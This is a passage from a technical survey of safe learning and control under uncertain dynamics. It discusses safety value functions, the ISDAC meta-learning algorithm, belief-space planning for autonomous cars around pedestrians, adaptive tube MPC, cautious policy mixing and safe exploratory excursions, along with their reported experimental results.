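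*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a pack of cards to distinguish two ways of learning. If one card is missing, an agent that keeps drawing and reshuffling will, with probability one, eventually see every other card and can then name the missing one. If one card is duplicated, the agent can only name the card it has seen most often. Drawing for longer can make an error as unlikely as the agent wants, but never impossible. Learning friction from measurements with unbounded noise is like identifying the duplicated card. The paper shows that deciding whether a strategy can get arbitrarily close to certain success takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. When it is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst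 case.

The tidal flat problem is also harder when probes are noisy. If the test patch gives the right answer only 90 per cent of the time and each probe carries its own 2 per cent risk, deciding after one probe gives a 0.88 probability of survival. The best plan is to repeat the probe until one answer has come up two more times than the other, which raises the probability to 0.94. Solving the Bellman equation gives this plan without a separate stopping rule.

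The example depends on the rising water, because on dry land the vehicle could stay put for ever with a safety value of 1, which no probe could improve. An agent that maximises only its safety value will probe when it has no option it already knows to be safe. When an agent does have such an option, any reason to probe must come from the reward.

### From the equation to a learning algorithm

Li and colleagues used the discounted equation to build Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC), a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. ISDAC's context encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over a short vector $\xi$, and at each step the agent samples one $\xi$ and uses it in place of the belief.

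The agent then uses two pairs of neural networks. In the first, a task actor proposes actions and a performance critic estimates their future reward. In the second, a safety critic estimates the discounted safety value of an action, and a safety actor outputs the action with the highest estimated safety value. If the safety critic's estimate for the proposed action is below $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead.

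The safety critic also shapes the task actor during training, with the aim that the actor rarely needs an override. The task actor maximises the estimated reward plus $\lambda$ times the estimated safety value, along with a term that keeps its actions varied. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by the Lagrangian method, like the multiplier on cost in posterior sampling, raising it when the average estimated safety of the task actor's actions is below $1-\delta$.

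One simplification removes much of what made the theory interesting. After a step to state $s'$, the safety critic learns towards the target

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g+\gamma_h\,g\,Q(s',a',\xi),$$

where $a'$ is the safety actor's next action. The same $\xi$ appears before and after the step, whereas the Bellman equation requires the updated belief $b'$. The critic therefore looks ahead as if the agent would learn nothing. On the tidal flat, if $\xi$ represented the even odds faithfully, the value of probing would be 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, slightly worse than committing blind. If $\xi$ represented one sampled context, such as "north is firm", the critic would rate the northern route as almost certainly safe, and the vehicle would still be lost half the time. The second case seems more likely, because the training procedure draws $\xi$ from data that the agent has already collected on the same task.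 The agent does update its encoder's output as it acts, so it learns passively, but its safety critic gives it no reason to probe.

### What the HalfCheetah tests measured

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. In one experiment, the robot had to run either forwards or backwards as fast as possible, with its speed limited to 6.0. In the other, it had to match a target velocity between 0 and 3 with its speed limited to 1.5, so about half of the targets conflicted with the limit. This second experiment used 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. In both, the agent had to infer the direction or the target from its rewards.

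The experiments compared ISDAC with PEARL, a widely used meta-learning algorithm with a similar encoder and no safety mechanism, and with a version of PEARL that adds a Lagrangian penalty on expected cost. Each method ran with three random seeds. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. The Lagrangian version broke it less often, but its violations were still well above zero. ISDAC had near-zero violations in both tests and earned competitive rewards. It performed about as well as PEARL on low-velocity targets, and it gave up reward to stay safe on targets above the limit.

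These are good results for enforcing a state-wise limit, but they provide little evidence about whether safety depends on belief. The tasks differ only in their rewards, while the robot's dynamics and the speed limit stay the same. Whether an action leads to a violation therefore doesn't depend on the task, so the exact safety value would be the same under every belief. A safety critic that received only the physical state could in principle have done as well.

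ISDAC also differs from the Lagrangian baseline in its safety critic, its separate safety actor and its override, and any of these could explain the improvement. An override alone helps a lot when the unsafe condition is as simple as running too fast. Li and colleagues left out three earlier safe meta-learning methods because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the same amount of data. The results come from only three seeds. The violation counts come from test episodes, so they don't show how often the robot broke the limit during training.

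The learned critic has no guarantee either. The proofs cover exact values on finite sets of contexts and actions, but the algorithm uses neural networks for the values, the policies and the belief. If the safety critic overestimates the safety of an action, the override doesn't trigger. If the safety actor is wrong, the override itself can cause a violation.

A more relevant test needs a hidden quantity that changes which actions are safe. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) built such a test, with a robot that doesn't know its own position. In the simplest version, it starts somewhere between −10 and 10 on a line and must reach the area around 0 without going past 10. Its sensor is most accurate at the edge of the unsafe region, so the robot must approach that region to get its best measurements. They combined a controller that heads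 for the goal with a learned controller that gathers information and a filter that changes unsafe actions. The table gives the share of 100 simulated runs that reached the goal safely, for this task and for a harder one in two dimensions.

| Added to the goal-seeking controller | Line | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Safety filter only | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Information gathering only | 0.03 | 0.40 |
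| Both | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In two dimensions, the filter alone kept the robot safe in 98 per cent of runs, but the robot got stuck because it never learned its position well enough to approach the goal. With information gathering alone, the robot nearly always reached the goal, but usually passed through the unsafe region. The formal guarantee of Vahs and colleagues is much weaker than these results. It bounds the risk between two measurements at 1 per cent, which guarantees only a 60 per cent chance of staying safe over 50 measurements, or ten seconds.

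### Planning around people

Most of the measured evidence on joint physical and belief space comes from robots that share roads with people. In this setting, the hidden quantity is a person's intention or type, which plays the role of the context. Unlike friction, a person can react to the robot and may even try to mislead it.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, treated a robot's learning algorithm as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's current estimate and whose inputs are a person's actions. They could then compute the longest the robot might take to become 90 per cent sure of the person's intention. They applied this to an autonomous car turning left while an oncoming car might go straight or turn. The car's plan guards against both possibilities until a chosen moment, then splits into one plan for each.

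With a uniform prior, splitting after a guessed 0.33 seconds left an average minimum gap between the cars of −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped. Splitting at the computed worst-case time left an average gap of 0.55 metres, and the car finished 3.42 metres from its goal. Guarding against both possibilities throughout left an average gap of 0.73 metres, but the car finished 6.88 metres from its goal. The standard deviations of these gaps were between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, so even the safer plans may sometimes have led to collisions. The robot in this analysis only observes, so it plans for future learning without probing.

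Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, added probing. Their car meets someone crossing the road who is either a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and a Segway can move much faster in one direction. They compute safety as a game over the physical state and the belief together:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(z),\;\max_{u}\;\min_{v\in\hat U(z)}V(z')\Big\}.$$

This version of the equation omits the terms for noise and for reaching a goal. Here $z$ is the information state, $g$ is now the distance to a violation, $u$ is the car's action and $v$ is the person's. A state is safe if $V$ is not negative. The set $\hat U(z)$ contains only actions that fit a type to which the car assigns at least a chosen probability, such as 0.2. The car can stop guarding against a Segway once it is fairly sure that it faces a pedestrian, and it starts again if the probability of a Segway rises back above the threshold.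 The safety guarantee assumes that the person never takes an action outside $\hat U(z)$, which is called the inference hypothesis.

In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to hide their type. The car steered left, which drew the person into a movement that showed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the right. Hu and colleagues compared their method with a car that acts on its best guess of the person's type and with one that always guards against every type, in 1,000 trials per condition. They used two models, solving the smaller one, with five state variables, almost exactly and using reinforcement learning to approximate the solution to the larger one, with 18.

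| Model and person's behaviour | Best guess: failures | Every type: failures | Deception Game: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, within the hypothesis | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Small, outside it | 16.4% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Large, within the hypothesis | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Large, outside it | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

In the small model, when the person acted within the hypothesis (the set of actions the car had inferred), Deception Game took 4.73 seconds on average, against 6.27 for the car that guarded against every type. In the large model, that cautious car collided or failed to finish within ten seconds in over 80 per cent of the trials in the table. The last row shows the risk of relying on inference. When an adversarial person acted outside the inferred set, Deception Game failed more than four times as often as the cautious car. The large model also shows how approximation reduces safety,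 since guarding against every type was perfectly safe with the near-exact solution but failed in up to 22 per cent of trials with the learned one.

A dual controller can also probe while a separate filter handles safety. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) pairs a dual controller with a filter that overrides it when a collision is imminent. Overrides tend to be abrupt and to hurt performance, so the planner also anticipates them, an idea from *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021). In two simulated driving scenarios with 50 trials each, the combination had no collisions. Its cost was 19 per cent and 25 per cent lower than that of the same dual controller without a filter, tuned to be as safe as possible. When the simulated drivers instead replayed recorded human trajectories, the filtered dual controllers still had lower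 costs than the filtered non-dual ones, but the advantage was statistically weaker, which makes sense because a recording cannot respond to a probe.

### Putting a number on a learned filter

A learned safety critic can still have a statistical guarantee. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, revisited the 18-variable crossing problem with a learned filter in belief space. In 1,000 trials against an adversarial person, the car with this filter stayed safe in 94.3 per cent and finished in 99.8 per cent. With a filter that used only the physical state, it stayed safe in 77.7 per cent and finished in 37.6 per cent.

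To certify the filter, Hu ran 20,000 simulated trials from random starting points inside the region that the filter rated as safe, with a slightly stricter threshold, and counted 438 failures. The certified failure rate $\varepsilon$ is the smallest one at which so few failures would have a probability of at most one in 100,000:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{438}\binom{20000}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{20000-i}\le10^{-5}.$$

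This gives $\varepsilon=2.66$ per cent, or certified safety of 97.34 per cent. The car's inference went wrong in 475 of the trials, and 338 of those ended in failure, so most failures began with a wrong belief.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting point whether inference would work, and certified only the starting points that passed. The classifier rejected about 4.7 per cent of starting points, and in those cases the car would hand control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000 and certified safety rose to 99.21 per cent. Without the classifier, the filter would have had to reject many more starting points to reach the same level of safety.

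The same procedure would work for a safety critic like ISDAC's if the designer can simulate it in enough contexts. The certificate covers only the distribution of the trials, which in Hu's case has one fixed adversarial person. For a car, it would cover only roads drawn in the same proportions as in the simulation, so the certificate depends on the prior, as an averaged budget does.

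## Cautious adaptation: staying safe in every context still possible

A car can be certified safe on average across simulated roads and still usually fail on a few of them. Cautious adaptation avoids this by requiring the agent to be safe in every context that is still possible. Data from the agent's ordinary actions rule out some contexts, which lets it act more boldly. In the method's basic form, the agent learns only passively, without choosing actions to gain information.

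Suppose a robot has to push a loaded cart as close as possible to a wall 10 metres away without touching it. A push of strength $u$ moves the cart $\theta u$ metres, give or take 0.1, where $\theta$ depends on the load and is between 0.5 and 1.5. The strongest push that is safe for every possible $\theta$ is 6.6, because $1.5\times6.6+0.1=10$. If the true $\theta$ is 0.8 and the error is zero on each push, this first push moves the cart 5.28 metres. Only values of $\theta$ between about 0.785 and 0.815 fit that result, so the robot can safely make a second push of about 5.67, which leaves the cart about 0.2 metres from the wall. If the robot did not use the first result to narrow the range of $\theta$, its strongest safe second push would be 3.08, which would leave the cart about 2.3 metres away.

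### A tube that narrows

Engineers usually implement this idea with model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one and plans again. A robust version plans a tube around the path that contains, for each future step, every state the system could reach under any context in the set and any disturbance within its bound. The whole tube has to stay inside the limits. The tube runs from 3.2 to 10 metres for the first push of the cart, and from about 9.6 to 10 for the second.

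Learning narrows the tube only if the controller also uses the data in its constraints. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) describes earlier designs that kept a fixed context set for the constraints and used the updated model only to predict performance. Such a controller chooses better among the same cautious plans, but learning never makes less cautious plans available to it.

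Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, let the data change both. Their system is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+d_t$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown and the disturbance $d_t$ stays in a known set $\mathbb D$. After each step, the controller narrows the set $\Psi_t$ of possible matrices by set-membership identification:

$$\Psi_t=\Psi_{t-1}\cap\big\{(A,B): x_t-Ax_{t-1}-Bu_{t-1}\in\mathbb D\big\}.$$

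The controller then updates its best estimate $(\hat A,\hat B)$ and rewrites the system as

$$x_{t+1}=\hat Ax_t+\hat Bu_t+w_t,\qquad w_t=(A-\hat A)x_t+(B-\hat B)u_t+d_t.$$

The term $w_t$ combines the real disturbance with the estimation error. The possible values of $w_t$ determine the width of the tube, so the tube narrows as $\Psi_t$ shrinks.

The controller must also never reach a state from which it has no safe plan. When the set of possible contexts shrinks, the rest of the previous plan stays safe, because it was safe for every context in the larger set. But a new estimate also changes the feedback law that the controller relies on after its planning horizon, so the new planning problem may have no solution. In that case Dey and Bhasin's controller returns to its previous estimate, for which a safe plan still exists. They prove that, with this backup, a controller that starts with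 a safe plan always has one.

The exact set of remaining contexts can gain corners with every measurement, which slows planning. Dey and Bhasin suggest that the controller stop updating the set when the number of corners reaches a limit. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* and *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) instead enclose the remaining contexts in a box, which includes some contexts that the data have ruled out but never becomes more complex. Köhler, Kötting and colleagues (2019) extend cautious adaptation to nonlinear dynamics in *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems*. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) covers systems whose state the controller cannot measure directly, by narrowing the possible initial states along with the parameters.

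The scheme does not guarantee that the set shrinks, as the pessimistic car on the 50-metre bend showed. The cart is an easy case because the strongest safe push is also very informative. A controller that holds a system steady at its target uses small inputs and learns little. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2019) derives conditions for persistent excitation that an optimiser can handle efficiently. It also discusses how to balance accurate estimation against good tracking, since the two call for different inputs.

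### Mixing in a bolder policy

Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm applies the same pattern to a list of policies. They write the constraint as $V_c(\pi)\ge0$, where $V_c$ is a discounted sum of terms between −1 and 1, so a policy with $V_c(\pi)\ge\xi$ has a safety margin of at least $\xi$.

Training takes place in a simulator, where violations are allowed. The algorithm draws many contexts from a distribution and reduces them to a short list of representatives, such that nearly every context lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. For each representative, it computes a near-optimal policy as a candidate. It also computes one safe policy $\pi_s$ that keeps the margin $\xi$ in every representative context. One way to find $\pi_s$, given in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025), is to repeatedly improve a policy in whichever context it currently violates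 the constraint most. For each representative, the algorithm stores the predicted reward and constraint value of both the candidate and $\pi_s$.

In the real, unknown context, the agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the candidate $\pi_l$ with the highest predicted reward.
2. It runs the mixture $(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l$, starting with $\alpha=0$. Before each run it draws one of the two policies with these probabilities and follows it to the end.
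3. It compares its average reward and constraint value so far with the values that training predicted for this mixture. If either differs by more than sampling error and the accuracy of training can explain, it drops the candidate and returns to step 1.
4. If the predictions have held for enough runs, it raises $\alpha$ and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. If the candidate that looks best matches the real context, the agent has found what it was looking for, and if not, the results eventually differ from the prediction. The agent can also rule out some candidates without running them. While $\alpha$ is zero it runs only $\pi_s$, but each candidate predicts how $\pi_s$ would perform in its context, and the agent eliminates those that predict wrongly.

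To set the first positive $\alpha$, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the candidate is as unsafe as possible, with a constraint value of $-1/(1-\gamma)$. By then the data have confirmed at least about half of the margin $v_s$ predicted for $\pi_s$. Leaving out small terms in $\varepsilon$, the mixture is safe if

$$(1-\alpha)\frac{v_s}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\ge0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\alpha_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

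With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, $\alpha_1$ is about 5 per cent. After that, results from the mixture put an upper bound on how unsafe the candidate can be, and the rule becomes $\alpha_{m+1}=3\alpha_m/(2+\alpha_m)$. Each update multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5, so eight more updates take $\alpha$ from 5 to 56 per cent.

The updates can take a long time. Each one needs about

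$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$$

runs, where $K$ is the planned number of runs, $\delta$ sets the confidence level and $v$ is the constraint value predicted for the current mixture. With a million planned runs, $\delta=0.001$ and the same $\gamma$ and margin, the first update takes about 71,000 runs. If the candidate only just meets its constraint, $v$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, and after a million runs the agent would still use the candidate less than half the time. These constants come from worst-case statistics, so a designer willing to give up the proof could move much faster.

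The mixture is also safe only on average. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, one run in twenty follows the candidate throughout, and a candidate meant for another context may violate the constraint badly. A tube controller, in contrast, has to keep every state within its limits.

Averaging has an advantage when the safe policies are not all connected. Vignola and colleagues, who require safety in many sampled models, guarantee a near-optimal policy only among those that can be reached from the starting policy through a continuous series of safe policies. If an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, every steering policy in between hits it, so an agent that starts on the left may never find a better route on the right. A mixture of the two policies avoids the obstacle because each run goes either left or right.

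### What a small safety margin costs

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint and the regret after $K$ runs is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal C K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)^3}\right).$$

$\mathcal C$ is the smallest number of contexts whose neighbourhoods of radius $\varepsilon$ cover nearly all of the distribution, and $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The second term grows linearly with $K$ because the candidates are only approximately optimal, but finer training reduces it.

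If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the acceptable loss of reward in the final policy, the number of samples the agent needs in the new context is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\mathcal C}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}\right),$$

with $\mathcal C$ measured at the much smaller radius $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. They also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy that meets the constraint with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses a family of contexts that differ only in their transition probabilities, so the agent has to work out which one it is in.

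The agent therefore needs more data to learn a new context when the margin is smaller, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose its estimate of a policy's constraint value could be too high by $e$. To be sure of meeting the constraint, it has to mix in the safe policy with a weight of $e/(e+\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the margin, and this reduces its reward. If $e=0.1$, that weight is 5 per cent with a margin of 2 but 33 per cent with a margin of 0.2. To keep the loss small, the agent has to reduce $e$ in proportion to $\xi$. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so the amount of data needed grows as $1/\xi^2$.

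The number of samples can grow faster than this, because $\mathcal C$ also grows as the margin shrinks. If the context is a single parameter with a Gaussian distribution, $\mathcal C$ is inversely proportional to the radius, so halving $\xi$ multiplies the number of samples by eight. If there are only finitely many contexts, $\mathcal C$ stops growing once the radius is small enough to separate them all.

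The lower bound holds even for an agent that can test any action in any state of the new context without consequences, as long as its final policy has to meet the constraint. It therefore does not come from the need for safety while learning. To see what caution during learning adds, Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse the algorithm without the safe policy. The first term of the regret bound then loses a factor of $1/(\xi(1-\gamma))$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, but total constraint violation can grow with $\sqrt K$. Both regret bounds are upper bounds, so the ratio shows how the extra regret from caution scales, not how much an agent would actually incur.

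Training helps when a few contexts cover most of the distribution. Without it, the best known guarantee with safe exploration replaces $\mathcal C$ with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When several unknown parameters are spread evenly over a range, $\mathcal C$ grows exponentially with their number, and Ni and Kamgarpour say that training then offers little benefit.

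The proof also places heavy demands on the simulator. The distance $\varepsilon$ between a context and its representative must be at most $\xi/1538$ when $\gamma=0.9$, and about $\xi/159{,}000$ when $\gamma=0.99$. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C$. With five representative contexts, 95 per cent confidence requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0012, and the training rule would then draw more than 100 million contexts. Drawing a friction value takes little compute, but comparing two contexts may require many simulations.

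### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent receives a reward of 10 per step once it reaches the goal and incurs a cost of 10 for entering certain cells in the third and fifth columns. The hidden context is a noise level between 0 and 0.5, usually near 0.3, which sets how often a random move replaces the intended one. The best route at low noise is a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, but at higher noise it is a longer path along the edge of the grid.

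The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 1.5. A single visit to an unsafe cell five steps into a run has a discounted cost of about 5.9, so a policy that makes such a visit in a quarter of its runs still counts as safe.

The experiment compared the algorithm with three others that also aim to stay safe while learning. Xu and Zhu's method starts from a policy that is safe in all training contexts and adapts it step by step. Each step has an explicit formula, and they prove that it satisfies the constraint and never lowers the reward. But Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the proof assumes the test task is known, which removes the problem of identifying the context. The other two, DOPE+ and LB-SGD, have no training phase. DOPE+ learns a model of the transitions, while LB-SGD improves the policy directly from its results.

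All four methods started from the same safe policy and met the constraint in all ten test contexts. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm had roughly 50 per cent lower regret than the best of the other three. Because the starting policy was the same, this advantage presumably comes from the list of candidates.

The grid suits the method well because there is one unknown, the algorithm can compare contexts by comparing noise levels, and a linear programme finds the best policy for each context. The starting policy was easy to compute because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at all lower ones.

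### Conservative policies and model ensembles

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced cautious adaptation, an early form of this idea for learned models. According to the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), the agent first trains an ensemble of neural networks on several different dynamics, without regard to risk. It then fine-tunes on the target system by taking risk-averse actions. Where the networks' predictions differ, the agent has reason to be careful. This is the softer kind of pessimism, based on the worst share of outcomes.

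The ensemble can also enter the constraint directly. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) evaluates each policy in every model of an ensemble and holds the highest predicted cost to the limit. A penalty that rises without bound near the limit keeps the policy away from it. In three simulated navigation tasks with camera images, this algorithm was the only one of three that stayed within the limit throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million of the 5 million training steps to become safe. One of them also used a learned model with uncertainty, and As, Krause and Sukhija credit much of the improvement to their optimiser, so the result does not isolate the effect of pessimism.

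Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a conservative policy $\hat\pi$, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent follows its own policy, but before each action $a_t$ it checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The sum is the cost the agent has accumulated so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes $a_t$ and then follows $\hat\pi$. If the check fails, $\hat\pi$ acts instead. For example, with a budget $d$ of 10 and a cost so far of 3, the agent may take $a_t$ if the discounted estimate is 5, but not if it is 8. Because $Q$ starts from the current state, it accounts for cases where a policy trained to drive slowly takes over in a fast bend.

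When the agent plans in its learned model, each simulated run ends as soon as the check would fail, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward $\hat\pi$ would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over to $\hat\pi$ whenever it can safely earn more reward itself. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain makes it explore actively. As the model improves, $Q$ falls and $\hat\pi$ takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected cost stays within the budget with high probability, and that the average regret shrinks towards zero.

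They make $Q$ pessimistic by adding a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step, and the proof needs this penalty to be large. With four state variables, $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 and plausible values for the other constants, an uncertainty of 0.001 in the predicted next state would add about 6 to the cost of each step. With a penalty that large, the agent would hand over almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate. Vignola and colleagues similarly complain that such penalties are often too conservative and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning.

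Wendl and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the starting policy was trained on. It stayed within the budget in all five and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed safe. They then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the starting one, and costs stayed within the budget throughout. The guarantee covers only expected cost, and the method needs a reset after each episode.

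### Is one policy safe in every context?

All of these methods need a safe starting point. Tube-based control usually assumes that one linear feedback law stabilises every system in the set. This assumption can fail even for a single state variable. If $x'=1.2x+bu$, with $b$ between 0.1 and 1.5, and the controller uses $u=-kx$, the state shrinks only if $bk$ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. For $b=0.1$ the gain $k$ must exceed 2, and for $b=1.5$ it must be below 1.47, so no single gain works for every $b$, although each $b$ has a gain that works.

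Dey and Bhasin choose the gain for the current estimate, and present this as a way to avoid a common gain and its single quadratic proof of stability. This relaxes the requirement less than it seems to, because they also assume that the law for the initial estimate can keep the state inside some bounded set under all of the initial uncertainty. For a linear system with disturbances in every direction, only a stabilising law can do that, so the first gain must still stabilise every system in the initial uncertainty set. Their controller avoids the shared quadratic proof, though, and can move to better gains later.

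For learned policies, the assumption can also exclude solvable problems. The best plan for the tidal flat, for example, requires remembering the result of a test. Ni and Kamgarpour's policies depend only on the current state, so they cannot use that result unless the state records it.

There is also a trade-off between this assumption and the next one. Designers can enlarge the set to be sure that it contains the true context, but fewer policies are then safe in every context in the set. If the car on the 50-metre bend allows for ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, its safe speed drops from 53 to 25 km/h. At that speed it uses so little grip that it learns almost nothing about whether an ordinary road is wet or dry.

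### Is the true context in the set?

Dey and Bhasin assume that their initial set contains the true matrices. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumed set with one built from data by least-squares estimation. After a finite number of measurements, the new set contains the true parameters with high probability, so the safety guarantees also hold with high probability. The method still assumes a linear system and bounded disturbances.

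The assumption is harder to check with neural networks, because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Krause, Sukhija and As concede that in many real settings it is difficult to verify that the true dynamics lie in the set their ensemble represents, and that their formal conditions are practically impossible to guarantee.

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the new context comes from the training distribution and leave distribution shift to future work. Their elimination test offers some protection. In an unfamiliar context, each candidate's predictions should eventually fail, and the agent could infer from the empty list, as it could from an empty context set, that training did not cover its situation. But the agent would be running $\pi_s$ until then, and nobody has shown that $\pi_s$ is safe in such a context. The algorithm also has no rule for what to do when the list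 is empty.

### Are violations in training harmless?

A simulated car can slide off the road as often as necessary without harm. These slides are useful because a model trained without examples of them has little basis for predicting one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* describes a related method that learns a safety critic from simple labels of safe and unsafe states, so it needs examples of both, and then reuses the critic on similar tasks.

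The harm returns when the examples have to come from real systems. Wendl and colleagues trained one of their starting policies on two million recorded transitions, but these came from a simulated task. Vignola and colleagues began their race car experiment with recorded drives of the real car. For a full-sized vehicle, someone would first have to collect such data safely.

Simulated violations also teach the agent only about the simulator's limits. If the simulated tyres lose grip more gradually than real ones, the safe policy may have a margin in every simulated context but none on the road. Training on more simulated contexts does not help if they all share the same error. The designer can require a larger margin in simulation to allow for this error, but fewer policies will then count as safe in every context.

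## Probing with a verified way back

Cautious adaptation can stall when ordinary actions reveal little, as they do for the pessimistic car that takes the 50-metre bend at 53 km/h. To learn faster, the car has to probe in a way it can recover from.

On a straight, empty stretch of road, the car could brake hard for 0.3 seconds and release the brake if the tyres slide. It would then be travelling more slowly than before, so the 53 km/h policy could take over whatever the friction is. The same test in the middle of the bend could send the car off the road. If the designer also forbids sliding, the car can run neither test without some risk of breaking that limit. A probe is therefore acceptable only if a backup policy is safe from every state in which the probe might end.

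Designers have built probing into controllers in three ways: a separate exploration phase before the task, a bonus for information in the planner's objective, and individual probes that the controller runs only after checking them.

### Exploring before the task

In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) study tasks that may be too risky to attempt at first. In one example, a free-floating robot has to carry a load of unknown mass past obstacles. It starts in a region where a simple controller keeps it safe with any load it might have. The algorithm first looks for a plan to the goal that is safe for every load consistent with the data so far. If it finds none, it plans an excursion that is equally safe, ends back in the starting region and gathers as much information as possible. After the excursion, the algorithm updates its model and searches again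 for a plan to the goal.

A safe excursion always exists, because the robot can stay in the starting region for another step. If an obstacle blocks the only route to the goal, the robot keeps exploring near its starting point and remains safe.

The safety guarantee covers the whole run. The robot's model is a neural network trained in advance on many different loads, and the robot updates only the last layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a confidence set contains the true last-layer weights at every moment of the run. Every plan is safe as long as it does, so the chance of any violation is at most $\delta$, however long the task lasts. If a controller only limits the risk at each step, the total risk can grow with the number of steps. At 1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent steps is 63 per cent.

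The excursions maximise

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\log\big(1+\varphi_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}\varphi_i\big),$$

summed over the steps of the plan, along with terms that discourage effort and high speed. Here $\varphi_i$ is the regressor for state variable $i$, and $\Lambda_i$ measures the information collected so far. With one unknown and a regressor of 1, a step is worth 0.35 nats when $\Lambda$ is 1 but only 0.005 when it is 100, so repeating a manoeuvre soon earns almost nothing.

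In simulation, Lew and colleagues tested the robot on 250 random problems, with a total mass between 25 and 60 kg and $\delta=0.1$. It reached the goal without breaking any constraint in 93.2 per cent of runs with low noise and 90.0 per cent with higher noise, after two or three excursions on average. A planner that treated the average model as exact and went straight for the goal succeeded in 19.6 and 37.2 per cent of runs, respectively. With low noise, raising $\delta$ to 0.5 did not change the success rate, and Lew and colleagues suspect that most of the failures came from computing the reachable states with a limited number of samples, which can miss some of them.

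They also tested the method on a real robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table. Its gas thrusters push with at most 0.4 N each, and with that force it would need 8 seconds to stop from 0.2 m/s. It therefore needs an accurate model of its dynamics before it moves near an obstacle. In the first excursion, it used almost no thrust and learned the table's tilt. A controller can learn this tilt whatever its input, like the constant headwind in the earlier example. A stronger push would have been unsafe at that point because the robot's uncertain mass made the outcome too unpredictable. Two further excursions used larger forces to learn the mass properties, and the robot then reached the goal within all its constraints. A planner that used only the average model hit obstacles.

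Lew and colleagues report that the method worked repeatedly in several obstacle fields, but they don't give a success rate for the real robot. The robot sometimes failed to reach the goal because noisy measurements made the model inaccurate, the optimiser found no plan, or the gas tanks ran low. In those cases it kept exploring within its starting region. In the Toyota Supra experiment, the car similarly made informative drives before drifting through a figure of eight.

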